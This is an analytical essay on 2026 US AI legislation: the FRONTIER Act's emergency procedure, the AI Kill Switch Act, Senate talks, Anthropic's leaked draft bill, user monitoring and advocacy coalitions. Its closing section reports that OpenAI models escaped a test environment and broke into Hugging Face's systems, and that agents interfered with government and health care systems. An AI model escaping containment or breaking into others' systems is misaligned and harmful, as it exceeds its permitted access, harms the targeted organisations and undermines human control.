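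1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary judgment and tells the developer, which gets a chance to respond and fix the problem. In a sufficiently urgent case the secretary may skip this step, but has to explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order.
3. If the secretary makes a full written finding, a final order can follow for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
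4. The developer can challenge the final order in federal court in Washington.

This would be a clear improvement on the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, which by the company's account included no details of the danger. The secretary would have to describe the risk and state what would end the order. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown could begin and end before any judge considered whether the danger was real.

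The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, so they could no longer use export law for that purpose. They might still try to use export law on other grounds, such as keeping technology from China, and a court would have to decide whether those grounds were genuine.

The bill's sponsors promoted it in different terms. Rep. Jay Obernolte stressed keeping pace "without undermining American innovation", and Trahan said Americans "deserve confidence" that companies develop the most powerful models responsibly. Each was probably addressing doubts within their own party. These different frames helped a Republican and a Democrat support the same text.

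The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft on state laws. It would override state requirements on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. But the bill's text bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers laws already in force.

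### A kill switch, a Senate deal and Anthropic's draft

A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents.

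In September, Cruz was negotiating an unfinished Senate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Semafor quoted Cruz and Klobuchar, the two lead negotiators, on the bill. Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails" for the risks of AI systems, a phrase that could cover almost anything. Cruz spoke of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out most of what people dislike about AI companies, including how they handle data.

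In September 2025, Cruz was drafting a bill to waive federal regulations for AI companies while they tested products, as Bloomberg Government's *Cruz AI Bill Takes Shape With Light-Touch Policy Backed by Tech* (2025) reported. A year later, the draft he was negotiating might require government approval before some models could launch, according to White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. The two positions are compatible if Cruz wants few rules for ordinary AI and strict ones for a few dangerous models, but the text was still private, so outsiders could not tell whether the bill drew that line.

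Further left, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed banning artificial superintelligence and temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. Casar also wanted a federal agency to oversee AI.

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it among lawmakers. After Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, the company "found itself on the defensive", according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill's thresholds for deaths and damage resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but that the bill differs from the act in two important ways.

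Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department without a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said auditors would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Critics also pointed out that developers could pay their evaluators. The FRONTIER Act also allows developers to pay auditors, as long as payment does not depend on the result, so licensing is the more important difference between the two proposals.

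The other difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic had demanded a fair legal process since its models went offline in June, and a judge's approval would provide one. The requirement would also have made that shutdown much harder, so the company had a strong interest in the protection it was proposing.

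Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The episode partly supports David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because Anthropic was drafting rules for its own industry and had chosen lenient ones on these points. But Sacks had accused the company of using fear to win burdensome regulation, and this draft angered people who wanted more regulation. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the section on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

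The table compares the four main plans. "None reported" means that press accounts of a plan mention no such provision.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Senate talks (September) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Obernolte (R), with cosponsors from both parties | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Cruz and Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | No sponsor named |
| **Testing** | Licensed assessors for the largest developers | None reported | Might require approval before launch | Registered but unlicensed evaluators |
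| **Blocking a model** | Commerce secretary, with later court review | Department of Homeland Security | Possibly, by withholding approval | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| **Monitoring users** | Nothing | None reported | Text not public | None reported |
| **Privacy** | Personal details may be removed from published reports | None reported | Text not public | None reported |
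| **State laws** | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | None reported | Text not public | Overrides some rules on the same three subjects |

### What the FRONTIER Act would mean for users

The bill uses "monitoring" to mean tracking the risks of a developer's own models. It neither requires companies to examine what customers type nor limits how they do so. If the bill passed, Anthropic could restore its original 30-day rule for everyone or abolish the rule without violating the Act.

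The bill would probably encourage monitoring indirectly, though. The largest developers would have to convince an assessor that they were controlling the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon. The assessor could reasonably ask how the company would notice a customer who spread the work over many innocent-looking requests. The company could answer that it stores prompts, and could then describe this to customers as part of a federal safety duty. Because the government would not have ordered the company to search the prompts, a search would be harder to challenge under the Fourth Amendment.

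Assessors could also ask for any records reasonably necessary for their work. Developers could impose confidentiality rules on them to protect trade secrets, but nothing in the text specifically bars them from seeing customers' conversations. A hospital that already worries about Anthropic's reviewers might therefore have to consider assessors too. Storing conversations in the customer's own cloud account should reduce that risk, because the developer would not hold them.

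The bill's privacy protection applies at the end of this process, when a developer may remove personal information from the published version of an assessment, along with anything whose disclosure would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy". State privacy laws would mostly survive because the override covers only the three safety subjects. California, for example, could still limit how long a company keeps prompts, provided it did not regulate how the company develops or releases models.

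The bill would change little about what developers report to the police. It would give them 24 hours to alert the police to a safety incident that could soon kill someone, but it defines such incidents as events like stolen model weights, a loss of control or an actual catastrophe. It would not require developers to report a user who described plans for a school shooting.

The bill would give users some help with hidden restrictions, because each model's public report would have to list restrictions that apply generally. Developers could black out details that protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", but they would have to explain the omission publicly and send the Commerce Department the full version. Anthropic's silent safeguard in Fable 5 applied only to certain requests, so a company might argue that it was not a general restriction.

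### Alliances across party lines

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about AI legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI rules, published the letter. Its signers included the progressive consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

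The letter is good evidence that support for binding rules crosses party lines among campaigners. It is weaker evidence that this support is evenly balanced, because most signers are consumer groups, AI safety campaign groups or government reform organizations, and few are openly conservative. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, signed it, but no member of Congress did.

The letter mentions neither privacy nor the monitoring of users. EFF and EPIC, which campaign on those subjects, are not among the signers, though they may not have been asked. Leaving those subjects out may have helped hold the alliance together, since a demand for closer checks on users might have divided its members.

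There were tensions even over the letter's stated demands. It warned senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", yet Public Knowledge, one of the signers, also backed the FRONTIER Act, which overrides state laws on catastrophic risk, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the letter, objected to the override and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. Capitol Releases also reports that Nat Purser, of the AI auditing group AVERI, called the revised bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted changes.

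Safety and civil-liberties groups may disagree about how closely to watch users, but they did work together to press the government to disclose what it asks of AI companies. That month, according to LaCasse, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than two dozen advocates from the left and right in asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework.

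### Sacks, Trump and the testing center

Sacks argued against new regulation at a Politico conference on the day of the coalition letter. He said the "hoax" was the idea that humanity would soon be extinct, and that existing rules already held AI companies responsible for harmful tools. He didn't reject federal legislation entirely, but said any new rule had to make sense. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican whose committee was reviewing the FRONTIER Act, told the same audience that it would be "extremely naive" to expect China to copy American limits. He also praised Obernolte for producing an actual bill, White reported.

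Sacks's point about existing law is stronger for harms that have already happened than for those a rule is meant to prevent. A company whose agent breaks into a hospital's network may face a lawsuit, but a lawsuit cannot make its rivals publish test results beforehand. Clem Delangue, chief executive of the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, worried about accountability even after harm has occurred. After an OpenAI agent broke into his company's systems, he said it was "too easy" to conclude that nobody was responsible because an agent did it.

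The largest developers were asking for rules themselves. On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements and for global standards even if they slowed progress. Anthropic's Sarah Heck told the Politico audience that businesses benefit from knowing "the rules of the road."

On September 29, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign a voluntary safety pact that he described as "almost a constitution" for "Super Intelligence", his administration's new name for AI. In KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), the Associated Press reported that founders and investors in San Francisco were delighted. It also judged the country further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier. That judgment is fair at the federal level, where Biden's reporting rule was gone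 and nothing binding had replaced it, but it overlooks the new state laws.

A voluntary pact leaves monitoring and restriction to each company, so customers still depend on company promises. It gives officials no new power over users' data, which is an advantage for people who fear government surveillance, but it does not solve the main problem for people who distrust the companies.

Both voluntary and compulsory plans need someone competent to test models. The Commerce Department has a center for this, long known as CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assessed one developer's proposal to make the center evaluate every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, the center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the center missed a deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on the center's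 staffing. The institute thought that, with roughly five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

That argument depends on the center being independent of politics, which its staff's informal reporting to the White House puts in doubt. When PBS News published the story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), on November 8, the center had already become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

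Informal reporting does not prove that anyone changed a test result. Presidents are entitled to direct the executive branch, and officials need to hear quickly about a dangerous model. But Anthropic, which was fighting the administration in court, has particular reason to worry about favoritism. A suppressed finding, or very different treatment of similar models, would be better evidence of interference.

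The FRONTIER Act would only partly solve the problem. Private assessors would do the routine checks, but a new under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would license the assessors, and the secretary alone would decide on emergency orders. Political appointees would hold those powers under either party. The requirements for written reasons and notice to Congress would make misuse easier to detect.

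### Campaign money and advertisements

Groups that wanted stricter rules or an end to preemption opposed the political groups that Silicon Valley firms had funded for the 2026 midterm elections. After the release of the draft that carried Trahan's name, Roll Call described one issue advertisement that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

The advertisement addressed preemption and did not directly concern stored prompts. It also pressured a Democrat who supported AI regulation, which shows that "for regulation" and "against regulation" describe the sides poorly. But a single advertisement is not enough to establish whether AI safety or privacy played much part in the campaign.

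Spending totals would not settle that either. A group funded by AI investors can attack a candidate over taxes or crime and never mention AI, because it aims to elect a friendly legislator. A useful study would collect the advertisements these groups paid for, count how many mentioned safety, privacy, jobs or data centers, and compare the results with those in similar races where the groups did not spend. Even then, a candidate's victory would be weak evidence of what voters thought about AI, because few rank it among their top concerns.

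### What the break-ins changed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. By autumn, AI agents had also interfered with government websites and health care data, according to an Associated Press report carried by KQED. Politicians who had argued about loss of control as a hypothetical could now cite actual incidents.

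Washington's attitude had begun to change before then. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. The summer's incidents came on top of that, and of Trump's June order on voluntary reviews. Their separate effect is clear in some cases and uncertain in others:

| Development | Link to the incidents | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
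| **Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI** | His letter asked 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack | Very strong |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI's disclosure | Strong on timing, but drafting may have begun earlier |
| **FRONTIER Act** | A cosponsor cited the escape as a reason to support it | Strong for the argument, weak for the bill's origin |
| **Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's talks** | People familiar with them mainly credited a researcher's resignation | Plausible but indirect |
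| **California's SB 813 and AB 1405** | Newsom signed them after the incidents | Weak, because timing alone proves little |

Hawley's inquiry is the clearest case because it would not have taken that form without the attack. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called OpenAI's test "reckless" and demanded answers by October 1. An inquiry can produce evidence for a bill, but it does not change the law.

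The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act published their first draft in early June, before the dramatic incident that could easily get credit for the bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, later said in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan that an advanced AI system had broken out "just this week", and that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill's changes reflected seven weeks of work, not a panicked response. It also suggests that the incident left Congress with fewer skeptics. This is plausible, but a count of members who changed position would be better evidence.

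In the Senate, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic seems to have mattered more than any single break-in. LaCasse cites Semafor's report that the resignation largely motivated the talks. The two causes are hard to separate, because the incidents may have made Coxon's warning more believable. In its letter, the coalition cited both, asking senators to respond to the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and to whistleblowers.

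The incidents did not lead to agreement on a remedy. Vice President JD Vance, whose Paris speech had played down safety, now told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop". But he still opposed global governance of AI and suggested building defenses. Less than two weeks later, the White House chose the voluntary pact.

The break-ins also complicated the argument over monitoring. In the Hugging Face case, the danger came from a developer's own models during a test, so keeping customers' prompts would not have prevented it. That supports closer checks on companies, but not reading subscribers' conversations. Yet customers also run agents, which work with their files and messages. To catch an agent going wrong in a bank's systems, a developer has to examine some of what the agent does there, which may involve the bank's confidential work.
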